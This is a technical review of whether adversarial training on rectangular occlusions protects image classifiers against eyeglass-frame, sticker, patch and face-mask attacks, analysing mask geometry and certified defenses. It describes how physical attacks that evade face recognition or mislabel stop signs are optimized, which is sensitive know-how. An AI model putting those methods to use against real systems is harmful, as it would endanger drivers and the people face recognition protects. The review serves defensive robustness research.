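# Does adversarial training on rectangles protect against eyeglass frames, stickers and other shapes?

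## Rectangle training and the shapes it is meant to resist

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture, such as the type of a traffic sign or the name of the person in a photograph. Slight, deliberate changes to the picture can make the classifier assign a wrong label. Pictures altered in this way are usually called adversarial examples. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with discovering that neural networks are vulnerable to them.

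The first adversarial examples added faint noise to the whole image. This is hard to do in the physical world, because an attacker can't alter everything behind a stop sign, such as the sky, and a camera would lose most of the faint noise. An attacker can instead stick something on the object, or wear it, and change the colors inside that small area as much as a printer allows. Researchers have built attacks of this kind from eyeglass frames, stickers, round patches and face masks.

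Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) proposed a defense in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2020. During training, software covers part of each picture with a rectangle of pixels chosen to mislead the network, and the network learns to classify the picture correctly anyway. They call the attack a rectangular occlusion attack (ROA) and the training method Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA). But eyeglass frames and most other things an attacker might wear or paste are not rectangles. If a network trained on rectangles also withstands an attack with a shape not used in training, its robustness shows shape transfer.

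### Attacks through a mask

Let x be the image, y its correct label, f the network and θ the network's learned parameters. The loss L(f(x; θ), y) is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Training changes θ to lower the loss, while an attack keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise it.

How well an attacker can do this depends on what they know. In a white-box attack, they know the network's architecture and parameters, so they can compute the gradient of the loss to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would worsen the network's prediction, and by how much. A black-box attacker doesn't know these details and has to query the network or develop the attack on a substitute model. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if it must produce a label chosen in advance. In face recognition, untargeted attacks are called dodging (the network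 no longer recognizes the attacker) and targeted attacks are called impersonation (the network identifies the attacker as a particular other person).

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, climbs the loss when an attacker uses it. Each step computes

x(t+1) = Proj( x(t) + α · sgn(∇L(x(t); θ)) )

The sgn function keeps only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount α. Proj then moves any value outside the permitted range back into it. Wu and colleagues take either 30 steps of size 8 or 50 steps of size 4 in their main face experiments, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 255.

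To confine an attack to a pair of glasses or a sticker, one more ingredient is enough. Let M be a grid of the same size as the image, with a 1 at every pixel the attacker may change and a 0 everywhere else. This grid is the mask, and the outline of its ones is the shape of the attack. The attacker now looks for the noise δ that solves

maximize over δ: L( f(x + M·δ; θ), y )

where M·δ multiplies the two grids pixel by pixel, so noise outside the mask vanishes. If δ can be as large as the attacker likes, up to the limits of black and white, then adding noise inside the mask amounts to replacing the pixels there. Wu and colleagues write all their physical attacks in this form. So do Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, a framework for testing how robust face recognizers are.

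The formula represents shape only through M, so two attacks can share the loss, step size and number of steps and differ only in M. Comparing them would isolate the effect of shape, but the best-known attacks also differ in other ways. Even in Wu and colleagues' tests, the eyeglass attack takes gradient steps with momentum at a learning rate of 20, the stop-sign attack uses the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.1, and the patch attack has to work on many images at once.

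### How the rectangular attack finds its place

DOA is a form of adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Adversarial training nests one optimization inside another. The inner one searches, within set limits, for the change to each training image that raises the loss most. The outer one adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss on the altered images. In practice, the trainer replaces each image with its attacked version and then trains as usual. Madry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient computed at the inner maximum gives a downhill direction for the whole problem.

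Their inner search could change every pixel, but only by a small amount. Wu and colleagues found that networks trained this way held up poorly against eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers, but much better against the faint, image-wide noise used in training. The problem seemed to be that the training attack differed from the real ones. DOA therefore keeps the outer optimization and replaces the inner attack with an ROA, which works as follows.

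1. Fix the height and width of the training rectangle.
2. Paint the rectangle mid-grey (127.5 in each color channel) and lay it over the image with its top-left corner at one point of a regular grid. Compute the loss. Repeat for every point of the grid and keep the position with the highest loss.
3. Hold the rectangle there and run PGD on the pixels inside it.
4. Train the network on the resulting image, with its correct label.

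In the mask formula, steps 1 and 2 choose M and step 3 chooses δ. The ideal attack would choose both together by running PGD at every position, but Wu and colleagues rejected that as too slow. Their face images measure 224×224 pixels and their grid has a stride (spacing) of 5 pixels, which makes up to about 2,000 positions. Thirty PGD steps at each would take about 60,000 gradient computations per image, while testing a grey rectangle takes only one forward pass through the network per position.

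Two thousand forward passes are still a lot, so there is also a faster version. It computes the gradient of the loss once, on the untouched image, and scores each candidate position by summing the squared gradient values over the pixels the rectangle would cover. It then tests a covering rectangle only at the C highest-scoring positions. Wu and colleagues set C to 30 for faces and 10 for traffic signs, and the shortcut slightly reduced robustness on faces.

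Both versions use a grey rectangle to find where hiding part of the image does the most harm, but adversarial colors might do more harm elsewhere. So the network trains against a strong rectangle, though not always the worst one. Later attacks search more thoroughly. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) lists one that runs gradient descent on position and content together, others that learn where to put the patch by reinforcement learning, and one that also optimizes the rotation and scale of a printed sticker. Neither of Wu and colleagues' search procedures rotates or resizes the rectangle.

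Training on faces used either a 100×50 or a 70×70 pixel rectangle, each covering about 10% of the image. Training on traffic signs, whose images measure only 32×32 pixels, used either a 10×5 or a 7×7 rectangle, each covering about 5%. The face networks trained on rectangular occlusion attacks (ROAs) for five passes over the data.

### Why a rectangle

Wu and colleagues asked what adversarial eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers have in common, since they look so different. They answered that both attacks use occlusion, covering part of the scene with an adversarial pattern. The attacker also needs the covering to look harmless. They argue that a few stickers on a stop sign pass for vandalism, while a printed poster over the whole sign would raise suspicion. In their view, this limits the size of the covering, "but not necessarily its shape or location."

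If size is the real constraint, a defender can train on whichever shape is easiest to handle and vary its position. A rectangle is described by two numbers for its size and two for its position, so a simple loop can try every position. It also keeps the changed pixels together. An older family of attacks limits only the number of changed pixels, so they can be scattered across the image in a way that no physical sticker could match. For a similar reason, Wu and colleagues made the training attack untargeted, so that the defender doesn't have to guess which wrong label the attacker wants.

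Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real occlusions need not be rectangular or have fixed dimensions, and they name the eyeglass frame as a clear counterexample. They also acknowledge that the ROA can place its rectangle anywhere, whereas a real attacker usually has less choice, since glasses, for example, have to sit on the nose. The training attack therefore has less freedom than a real one in shape but more in position, and their argument does not establish which difference matters more. They close the paper by asking whether training on other types of occlusion would work better.

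### The attacks it has to withstand

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled face-recognition networks with printed, patterned eyeglass frames. The attack could change only the front of the thick-rimmed frames, which covered about 6.5% of a 224×224 face image. It started from a solid color and adjusted the colors by gradient descent for at most 300 steps. At every step it randomly shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, so that the pattern would still work when the glasses slipped. For the printed version, a single pattern also had to work on many photographs of the wearer, have similar colors in neighboring pixels, and use only colors the printer could reproduce. A printed pair cost about 22 cents.

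On digital images, the frames let every simulated attacker dodge recognition by all three networks tested. With real glasses, three members of the team dodged recognition in 80% to 100% of their photographs. The 80% came from a man who was the only person in one network's training set who wore glasses. The ordinary frames never fooled that network, and he succeeded only after the team enlarged them to 10% of the image. This is an early hint that area matters, though it comes from one person and one network.

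**Stickers on stop signs.** Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked a traffic-sign classifier with black and white stickers. The position of the stickers affected the strength of the attack, so they first looked for the most vulnerable parts of the sign. They did this by computing noise over the entire sign with a penalty that favors changing few pixels, which concentrates the noise in those parts. Then they restricted the noise to those parts with a mask and computed it again. One version looked like graffiti lettering and another like abstract art. They tested both from 15 combinations of distance and angle. The lettering made the network classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 66.67% of cases, and the abstract art did so in all of them.

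Wu and colleagues tested DOA on stop signs using a mask from this work. They described the mask as "a collection of small rectangles," which fits the abstract art and not the lettering. Unlike the training rectangle, the mask is in several pieces, but each piece is itself a rectangle. Success against it is therefore evidence that DOA resists scattered masks, but little evidence that it resists curved or ragged ones.

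**The round patch.** Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a sticker that would work on any scene. They replace part of the image outright, and their method allows the patch any outline. The attack looks for the one patch p that maximizes

the average of log Pr( target label | image with p pasted in )

where the average runs over random images, positions, sizes and rotations. The result is universal, which means that the attacker can print it without knowing where it will end up. In their demonstration a network that had labeled a photograph "banana" with 97% confidence labeled it "toaster" with 99% confidence once the sticker lay on the table. The price of universality is size: such a patch has to be much larger than an attack made for one image and one position.

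The original patch was a disc, but Wu and colleagues tested DOA with a square and wrote that they did not expect the choice to matter in practice. They may be right, but their patch results do not show whether DOA protects against discs. A network trained on rectangles and attacked with a square faces a different size, content and sometimes rotation, but nearly the same shape.

**Face stickers and face masks.** Tong and colleagues added two attacks on face recognizers. One puts stickers on both cheeks and the forehead, which they chose because these areas matter less for recognition than the area around the eyes. The stickers are typically rectangles and together cover about 20% of the image, twice the area of Wu and colleagues' training rectangles. The other attack prints a grid of colors on a cloth face mask. The names can mislead here too, because the stickers differ from the training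 rectangle in number, total area and position, and only the face mask has a new outline.

*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide faces from recognition, treats the eyeglass frame as the founding example and describes later attacks that use face masks and medical bandages. In the bandage attacks, the attacker also optimizes the bandage's size and position. Traffic-sign research still uses the older attacks. The test attacks in *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) include Brown and colleagues' patch, the ROA, and Eykholt and colleagues' stickers. A variant of the Eykholt attack with multiple stickers was the strongest of those tested.

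### Putting numbers on a shape

Wu and colleagues report how much of the image their masks cover but do not measure the outlines in any other way. Finding out which property of a shape predicts transfer requires a few more measurements.

Area share is the fraction of the image's pixels that the mask covers. A 70×70 square covers 4,900 pixels, or 9.8% of a 224×224 image.

Boundary length is the total length of the mask's outline, including the edges of any holes. For the 70×70 square, it is 280 pixels. A square frame 182 pixels wide on the outside and 168 on the inside has the same area, 4,900 pixels, but a boundary length of 1,400 pixels.

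Compactness is 4π times the area, divided by the square of the boundary length. A disc scores 1, the highest possible value, and a thin strip scores close to 0. A square of any size scores π/4, or about 0.79.

Connectedness is the number of separate pieces in the mask. For example, cutting the 70×70 square into four 35×35 squares and spreading them over the face keeps the area the same but increases the number of pieces from one to four.

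All the masks in the following table cover 9.8% of a 224×224 image.

| Mask | Boundary length (pixels) | Compactness | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc, 79 pixels across | 248 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Square, 70×70 | 280 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Strip, 196×25 | 442 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Four separate squares, 35×35 each | 560 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Square frame, 7 pixels wide | 1,400 | 0.03 | 1 |

The four small squares together have a lower compactness than the strip, even though each square alone would score 0.79. A mask can thus have a low compactness because it is thin, has holes or is in pieces. Eyeglass frames score low because they are thin and surround two openings, and stop-sign stickers score low because there are several of them. Compactness alone might not distinguish these two masks.

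Among masks of equal area, boundary length determines compactness, and the longer the boundary, the less compact the mask. An experiment that holds area constant therefore cannot separate the effects of the two. Separating them requires masks of different sizes, since doubling the side of a square doubles its boundary length but does not change its compactness.

A circle drawn on a pixel grid has a stepped edge, so counting pixel edges gives a boundary of four times the diameter. This lowers the disc's compactness to about 0.62, below that of the square. The values in the table use the smooth outline. Boundary length in pixels also grows with image resolution, so comparing 32×32 traffic signs with 224×224 faces requires a common unit, such as the side of the image.

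None of these measures captures position, which Eykholt and colleagues found to matter. In the sample images that Wu and colleagues print, the ROA placed its rectangles over the eyes and upper lip of the faces it attacked. Eyeglass frames also sit over the eyes, so a network trained on such rectangles may withstand the frames partly because it has learned to do without the region around the eyes. That part of its resistance would depend more on the rectangles' location than on their shape.

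### Counting successes

The literature uses two measures of success. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the network still classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share on which the attack achieves its aim. A dodging attack succeeds when the network gives any wrong answer, so its success rate is one minus the robust accuracy if both are measured on the same images.

Attack success rate and robust accuracy often do not add up to 100%. Eykholt and colleagues count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, to avoid counting mistakes it would have made without the stickers. Suppose a network gets 95 of 100 clean images right, and an attack turns 38 of those 95 into errors. By their rule, the attack success rate is 38 out of 95, or 40%. Robust accuracy over all 100 images is 57%, and subtracting that from 100% would give a success rate of 43%.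 The gap widens as accuracy on clean images falls, and defenses often lower that accuracy.

With targeted attacks, robust accuracy can be much lower than one minus the attack success rate. Eykholt and colleagues put a sticker on a coffee mug to make a network classify it as a cash machine. The network did so in 71.4% of the views and gave other wrong answers in the rest. Robust accuracy was therefore zero, whereas subtracting the targeted success rate from one would have given 28.6%.

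Robust accuracy also depends on how thoroughly the attack is optimized. A network that withstands a few PGD steps may fail after a few hundred, so the measured value is an upper limit on its accuracy against the worst filling of the same mask. Wu and colleagues, however, add their glasses and stickers to digital images and never print them. Because a printed attack must also work despite odd angles, bad light and imperfect ink, they regard their results as a lower bound on robustness to the physical versions.

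## What geometry alone says about transfer between shapes

Two geometric arguments bear on transfer between shapes. The first is a proof that a network that fully withstands a rectangle also withstands any mask that fits inside it, but DOA does not meet the proof's conditions. The second is based on counting how many of the network's internal values a mask can disturb. It gives only rough predictions, which depend on how a disturbance is defined. Calculations below without a cited source are arithmetic on idealized outlines, not published results.

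### Shapes that fit inside the rectangle

Suppose a network labels an image correctly however an attacker fills a rectangle R. It then also labels the image correctly however the attacker fills any shape S that lies inside R. The proof takes two lines:

1. A filling of S leaves every pixel outside S unchanged, so it leaves every pixel outside R unchanged.
2. It is therefore one of the fillings of R, and by assumption none of those changes the label.

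This holds for any network, and S may be curved, have holes or be in several pieces. It also means that worst-case robust accuracy against S cannot be lower than against R.

This argument works only if S fits inside the rectangle. A 70×70 square can hold a disc 70 pixels across, which covers about 3,850 pixels. A disc with the same area as the square is 79 pixels across and sticks out on all four sides. If two different masks have equal area, neither fits inside the other, so containment can't settle any comparison that holds area constant.

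A rectangle that covers a scattered mask, such as the stickers on a stop sign, must be large enough to hold all the pieces. For *PatchGuard* (2020), a defense with provable guarantees, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues suggest treating several patches as one large region, but warn that the region may become too large if the patches are far apart. Other certified defenses, including *PatchCleanser* (2021), also rely on covering the attacker's mask with a larger one.

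### Why the proof does not cover DOA

Eyeglass frames are probably too wide to fit inside the rectangles used in training. The longer training rectangle in Wu and colleagues' face experiments measures 100×50 pixels. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), a follow-up to the original eyeglass attack, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues trained a network to draw adversarial frames with a fixed outline, as images 176 pixels wide and 64 pixels high. Two of the four face recognizers they attacked take 224×224 images. A frame pasted onto such an image at its original size would be 76 pixels wider than the training rectangle. A rectangle large enough to hold the frame would cover 22% of the image, more than twice the area used in DOA training.

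DOA also does not establish the premise for the rectangle itself. The proof needs a network that withstands every filling, but DOA trains only on the one filling that PGD finds for each training image. Another filling, or a rectangle on a new image, may still fool the network.

Containment is still useful for checking experiments. Suppose an attack through a small shape fools a DOA network, but a rectangular attack on the same image fails at a position where the rectangle covers that shape. If both attacks may change pixels by the same amount, some filling of the rectangle must fool the network, because the rectangular attack could make the same changes as the small one and leave the other pixels alone. The rectangular attack was too weak to find such a filling, so the result is not evidence about the effect of shape.

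That proviso may fail in Wu and colleagues' face experiments. They limited the noise in the training rectangle to 255/2, half the pixel range, but let the eyeglass attack use any valid pixel value. If they added the noise to the original photograph, training could make a black pixel no lighter than mid-grey, while the eyeglass attack could turn it white. If they added it to the grey rectangle from the position search, training could produce any value from black to white, just as the attack could. Their pseudocode covers only the position search, so it does not show which they did.

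### How many windows a mask touches

Most of the networks in these experiments are convolutional. They process an image in layers, and each value in a layer is called a feature. A feature depends on a limited window of pixels, called its receptive field. Receptive fields grow with depth. They may be 3 pixels wide in the first layer, while Xiang and colleagues give 483 pixels for the last features of ResNet-50, a common image classifier.

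A mask can affect a feature only if it touches the feature's window. Let the window be m+1 pixels wide, and let it move one pixel at a time. Along one axis, it touches a segment of length a in a+m positions. Ignoring the image borders, the number of windows that an a×b rectangle touches is therefore

(a+m)(b+m) = area + m · (boundary length)/2 + m²

Xiang and colleagues use the same count in their defense. For a patch p pixels wide, a receptive field r pixels wide and windows spaced s pixels apart, they calculate that the patch affects at most ⌈(p+r−1)/s⌉ features along each axis, where the brackets mean rounding up. With s=1 and r=m+1, this is p+m.

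The area term dominates in shallow layers, where m is small, and the boundary term matters more in deeper layers. With m=40, a 70×70 square touches 110×110 = 12,100 windows. The original eyeglass frame covers 6.5% of a 224×224 image, or about 3,260 pixels. Unrolled into a 12×272 strip, it touches 52×312 = 16,224 windows, although its area is a third smaller than the square's. The strip touches more windows than the square once the windows are at least 13 pixels wide.

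But real glasses have rims, and bending the strip into rims lowers the count, because a window that touches two parts of the frame counts only once. The effect can be large, as two simplified pairs of glasses show. Each is a rectangle with two rectangular openings and covers about the same area as the strip. The narrow pair has bars 12 pixels wide, and the wide pair has bars about 6.5 pixels wide.

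| Mask | Area (pixels) | Boundary length (pixels) | Compactness | Windows touched, m=2 | Windows touched, m=40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 70×70 | 4,900 | 280 | 0.79 | 5,184 | 12,100 |
| Rectangle, 100×50 | 5,000 | 300 | 0.70 | 5,304 | 12,600 |
| Strip, 12×272 | 3,264 | 568 | 0.13 | 3,836 | 16,224 |
| Narrow glasses, 100×48 | 3,264 | 520 | 0.15 | 3,780 | 12,320 |
| Wide glasses, 176×64 | about 3,280 | about 1,000 | 0.04 | about 4,280 | about 21,600 |

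The narrow glasses would fit inside the 100×50 training rectangle and touch fewer windows than it does. Their 24×32-pixel openings are too small to contain a 41-pixel window, so the glasses touch exactly as many windows of that size as a solid 100×48 rectangle would. The wide glasses touch nearly as many as a solid 176×64 rectangle. Boundary length is therefore a fair guide only while the windows are small enough to fit inside the openings. For larger windows, the mask's extent across the face matters instead.

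Even this difference disappears in the deepest layers. A 483-pixel receptive field is larger than the 224-pixel image, so nearly every mask touches nearly every window.

Xiang and colleagues provide a partial check on the geometry by testing PatchGuard against rectangles of various proportions, using a network with 17-pixel receptive fields spaced 8 pixels apart. By their formula, a 48×48 patch can affect 64 features and a 16×144 patch 80, although both cover 2,304 pixels. Certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, was 14.2% for the square and 11.7% for the 16×144 patch, the lowest of the nine shapes tested. Turning that patch by 90 degrees raised accuracy to 13.7%. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset, the turned patch did slightly better than the square, with 80.4% against 79.4%. A quarter turn doesn't change area, boundary length, compactness or the number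 of windows touched, so something else, perhaps the position of objects in the photographs, must account for the difference between the two orientations. Xiang and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends largely on the number of patch pixels rather than on shape. However, their patches vary in area only between 2,112 and 2,304 pixels, and the 16×144 result suggests that long patches lower accuracy slightly more. That effect partly reflects PatchGuard's design, since it masks as many features as the formula gives, so an ordinary network trained with DOA may not behave the same way.

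### Touching a window is not the same as controlling it

Counting every touched window equally overstates the power of thin shapes, because a feature depends much more on the center of its window than on the edges. Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five pixels and two layers of three-cell-wide filters. The final value uses the middle pixel three times and each end pixel once. With three layers, the ratio of middle to end pixel uses is seven to one.

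They also attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the image and checked which label each of its last features would give on its own. On ImageNette, the share of these labels that were wrong rose from 15.3% to 56.4%. Many features therefore kept the right label even though the patch lay within most receptive fields. Yet the network as a whole misclassified 99.1% of the attacked images. It averages its features, and the attack can make some of them large enough to outweigh the rest, an effect that counting windows does not measure.

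*Square Attack* (2019) offers a geometric argument that favors compact shapes instead. The attack is a black-box method that changes one square region after another at random and keeps the changes that help. Its authors consider the first layer of a network whose filters are s pixels wide and whose weights the attacker doesn't know. A change of limited size can alter a filter's output most when it covers the filter's entire window. An a×b rectangle completely covers (a−s+1)(b−s+1) windows, and the authors prove that, for a given area, a square or the nearest thing to it covers the most. If s=m+1 and the rectangle is at least m pixels wide and high, this number can be written as

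(a−m)(b−m) = area − m · (boundary length)/2 + m²

This is the earlier formula with the sign of the boundary term reversed, so a long boundary, which helps an attacker who only needs to touch windows, hurts one who needs to fill them. With 3-pixel windows, the 70×70 square fills 4,624 windows and the 12×272 strip fills 2,700. With 41-pixel windows, the square fills 900 and the strip none. If a mask only needs to cover the center of a window, the count equals the mask's area and doesn't depend on its boundary.

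In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares, 93 with other rectangles and 339 with the same number of pixels scattered at random. All three versions eventually fooled the network every time. Each square is one step in a search that may change the whole image, but can change each pixel only slightly. So the experiment shows that squares make the search faster, but not that a square mask does more damage than a thin one.

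### What attacks on undefended networks suggest

Some studies have varied the size, outline or position of an adversarial patch and measured how strong the attack was. They did not test whether robustness transfers from one shape to another, but they give some idea of which properties might matter.

Of the geometric properties, area has the most consistent evidence of affecting how well a patch works. *Area is all you need* (2023) reports that shrinking a patch made it less effective against object detectors, and that total area was the larger factor in its effectiveness. *AdvScene* (2026), which tests patches in reconstructed 3D scenes, found that larger patches were generally stronger and that switching between round and square had a weaker effect. Both of those shapes are compact, so the comparison reveals little about thin eyeglass frames.

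*The Outline of Deception* (2025) tests much thinner shapes, attacking traffic-sign classifiers with rings along the edge of the sign. The attack success rate rose with the width of the ring. Widening a ring inward increases its area but slightly shortens its total boundary, because the inner circle shrinks. The result is therefore evidence that area matters more than boundary length, at least for rings. But wider rings are also more compact and cover more of the sign's content, so area may not fully explain the result.

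In infrared attacks, the area of a patch clearly isn't enough to determine whether it works. An infrared camera records heat, so a printed pattern is of little use and the attacker has to rely on the patch's outline and position. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) describes patches meant to hide pedestrians from both ordinary and infrared detectors. With outlines optimized for each pedestrian, the attack succeeded 73.33% of the time. Replacing them with simple shapes of the same size in the same place cut this to 15% for circles and to between 0% and 5.83% for squares, rectangles and triangles. Neither area nor position can explain the drop. But this attack optimizes the outline, whereas an eyeglass attack optimizes the colors, so the result may not apply to masks that the attacker can fill freely.

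A patch's position also affects how well it works. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023), the success rate was 93.60% when the attacker optimized both shape and location, lower when the attacker optimized only one, and 0% with neither. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* pasted ten ready-made patches, in three sizes, at every second pixel position on 50,000 ImageNet images, and found that some locations were consistently more vulnerable than others.

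The number of pieces may also matter. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) found that, at a total area of 1%, two squares reduced a certified defense's performance more than one rectangle did.

### Predictions for the experiments

Applying these ideas to DOA requires assuming that a network trained on rectangles learns to tolerate a certain amount of disturbance, whatever its shape. Geometry alone can't justify that assumption. If it holds, the disturbance could be measured by area, compactness, boundary length or location. The table compares several masks with a 70×70 training square. "Harder" means that robust accuracy should be lower against the mask than against the square.

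| Test mask | If area decides | If compactness decides | If boundary length decides | If location decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc of equal area, same center | Same | Easier | Easier | About the same |
| Eyeglass frame, 6.5% of the image | Easier | Harder | Harder | Easier if training rectangles often covered the eyes |
| Square of twice the area, same center | Harder | Same | Harder | About the same |
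| The 70×70 square, moved to a place that training rarely covered | Same | Same | Same | Harder |

The eyeglass frame is the best mask for separating the effect of area from the effects of compactness and boundary length. If DOA networks withstand it as well as they withstand rectangles, its thin outline cannot be a serious obstacle, but either its smaller area or its position over the eyes could explain the result. To find out which, researchers would have to move the frame or train on rectangles that stay away from the eyes. The larger square separates the effect of compactness from that of boundary length.

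## Certified tests of square-trained models on other shapes

In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) trained networks to withstand squares, then tested them on lines, diamonds and parallelograms. All the shapes had the same number of pixels, to separate the effect of a mask's outline from that of its area. The researchers measured certified accuracy, the share of images for which they could prove that no filling of the mask changes a correct answer. Because the proof covers every filling, the result doesn't depend on how good an attack they can find.

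Chiang and colleagues train the network on a bound that covers all fillings at once, whereas DOA trains it on one harmful filling per image. Their images, which are much smaller than face photographs, come from MNIST, a set of 28×28 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 color photographs of ten kinds of objects.

### Interval bounds

The method, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces each number in the network with an interval that contains it whatever the attacker does. For a mask at one position, it works as follows.

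1. Give every pixel inside the mask the interval from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Every other pixel keeps its exact value.
2. Pass the intervals through the first layer. If an interval has center c and half-width r, a layer with weights W and bias b produces the new center Wc + b and the new half-width |W|r, where |W| means that all weights are made positive.
3. Apply the activation function to both ends of each interval. This is valid because common activation functions never decrease.
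4. Repeat for the remaining layers. At the end, compute the lowest possible value of the correct label's score minus each other label's score. If none of these margins is negative, no filling at this position can change the answer.

Suppose x and y are two masked pixels and a feature computes 2x − y. Both pixels have center 0.5 and half-width 0.5, so the feature has center 0.5 and half-width 1.5, and its interval runs from −1 to 2. The interval is exact because the attacker can reach 2 with a white x and a black y, and −1 with the reverse.

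The attacker may put the mask anywhere, so Chiang and colleagues repeat the calculation for every position and keep the worst margin. A 5×5 square has 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image. They can certify the same network against a new shape by changing only which pixels receive the wide interval in step 1.

During training, the worst margins replace the network's ordinary scores in the loss, so lowering the loss raises the margins. Starting with wide intervals makes this training unstable, so Chiang and colleagues started with intervals of zero width and widened them over the first 61 passes through the data for MNIST and 121 for CIFAR-10. They estimated that bounding every position at every step would take almost 15 days for their largest network. Training that network on 20 random positions per image took about 15 hours. They still checked every position when they computed the final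 certificates.

### The shape test

The table gives the certified accuracy of networks trained only on squares. Each row has a different pixel count, which is the same for the training square and the test shapes.

| Dataset | Pixels | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 91.6% | – | 92.5% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| MNIST | 16 | 69.4% | 55.4% | 46.7% | 68.13% | 70.2% |
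| MNIST | 25 | 59.7% | 50.9% | 32.4% | 53.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 50.8% | – | 46.1% | 48.6% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 36.9% | 29.0% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 30.3% | 25.1% | 29.0% | 30.1% | 30.7% |

Unlike the other shapes, some of the rectangles had slightly more pixels than the square. Chiang and colleagues tried several combinations of width and length and reported the worst result. The figures in the rectangle column therefore reflect extra area as well as shape, and taking the worst of several rectangles lowers them further.

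Chiang and colleagues call the transfer surprisingly good, with a loss of 5% or less "in most cases" on MNIST and 6% or less on CIFAR-10. This is a fair description for diamonds and parallelograms, where the largest loss is 6.1 percentage points and the model sometimes does better against the parallelogram than against the square. Containment can't explain these results, because a different shape with as many pixels as the training square can't fit inside it.

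Across MNIST, however, "most cases" means six of eleven. The 16-pixel line lowers certified accuracy by 22.7 points and the 25-pixel line by 27.3, which leaves little more than half of the square's score. Of the eleven CIFAR-10 results, only the one for the 16-pixel rectangle falls by more than 6 points.

### Lines on digits and on photographs

Chiang and colleagues attribute the losses on lines to their smaller overlap with the training square. Another possible reason is the number of filter windows that a mask touches. The shape test's scores on squares match those of a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and a five-layer one on CIFAR-10, both of which begin with 3×3 filters. Ignoring the image borders, a 4×4 square touches 6×6 = 36 of these 3×3 windows, while a 1×16 line touches 3×18 = 54. The next table compares both explanations with the results.

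| Pixels | Most line pixels that fit in the square | Windows touched: square | Windows touched: line | Change on MNIST (points) | Change on CIFAR-10 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 18 | +0.9 | −4.7 |
| 16 | 4 | 36 | 54 | −22.7 | −4.8 |
| 25 | 5 | 49 | 81 | −27.3 | −1.3 |

On MNIST, both explanations correctly predict the order of the accuracy losses. As the line gets longer, less of it fits inside the square, it touches more windows relative to the square, and accuracy drops further. Compactness would predict the same order. On CIFAR-10, all three explanations fail, because the longest line reduces accuracy the least. The number of possible positions doesn't explain this either, since a 25-pixel line has fewer than a 5×5 square on both datasets.

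Counting windows also leaves out how much of each window the attacker controls. Each masked pixel lies in nine 3×3 windows, whatever the mask's shape. By the rule in step 2, the half-widths of a filter's intervals therefore add up to the same total for any two masks of equal area that stay clear of the border. This uncertainty is more concentrated for the square, which has an average of 4 masked pixels in each window it touches, compared with about 2.7 for the line. The mask's area therefore affects the bound directly through the first layer, while its outline matters only through how the later layers transform the spread of uncertainty.

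The images may explain part of the difference between the datasets. A thin line across a digit can look like a pen stroke, but a thin line across a photograph of a truck doesn't look like part of another object. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. It presents a method for proving that small local changes can't alter a digit's label. In one case where the proof failed, the calculation produced a change that looked like the beginning of a 0 drawn over a 2. If strokes are the reason, the MNIST losses are weak evidence about eyeglass frames on faces. But the images may not be the whole explanation, because Chiang and colleagues also used different networks for the two datasets, and apparently trained the MNIST network on all positions and the CIFAR-10 network on a random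 sample of them.

### A weaker network or a looser bound

Certified accuracy can fall even when the network makes no more mistakes, because IBP ignores how features depend on each other. In the earlier example, a feature computed 2x − y and had an interval from −1 to 2. Suppose a second feature computes y − 2x, with an interval from −2 to 1, and the next layer adds the two. The sum is always zero, but IBP gives it an interval from −3 to 3, as if the attacker could set each feature separately. Intervals that are too wide can make a certificate fail when no harmful filling exists.

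Training on squares keeps these errors small for squares. Chiang and colleagues checked this with a gradient attack on 400 randomly chosen images. Against 5×5 squares on MNIST, the networks classified 66.1% of the attacked images correctly, and certified accuracy was 62.0%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 29.1% and 24.9%. Apart from sampling error, true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures, so the bound for squares must be close to it.

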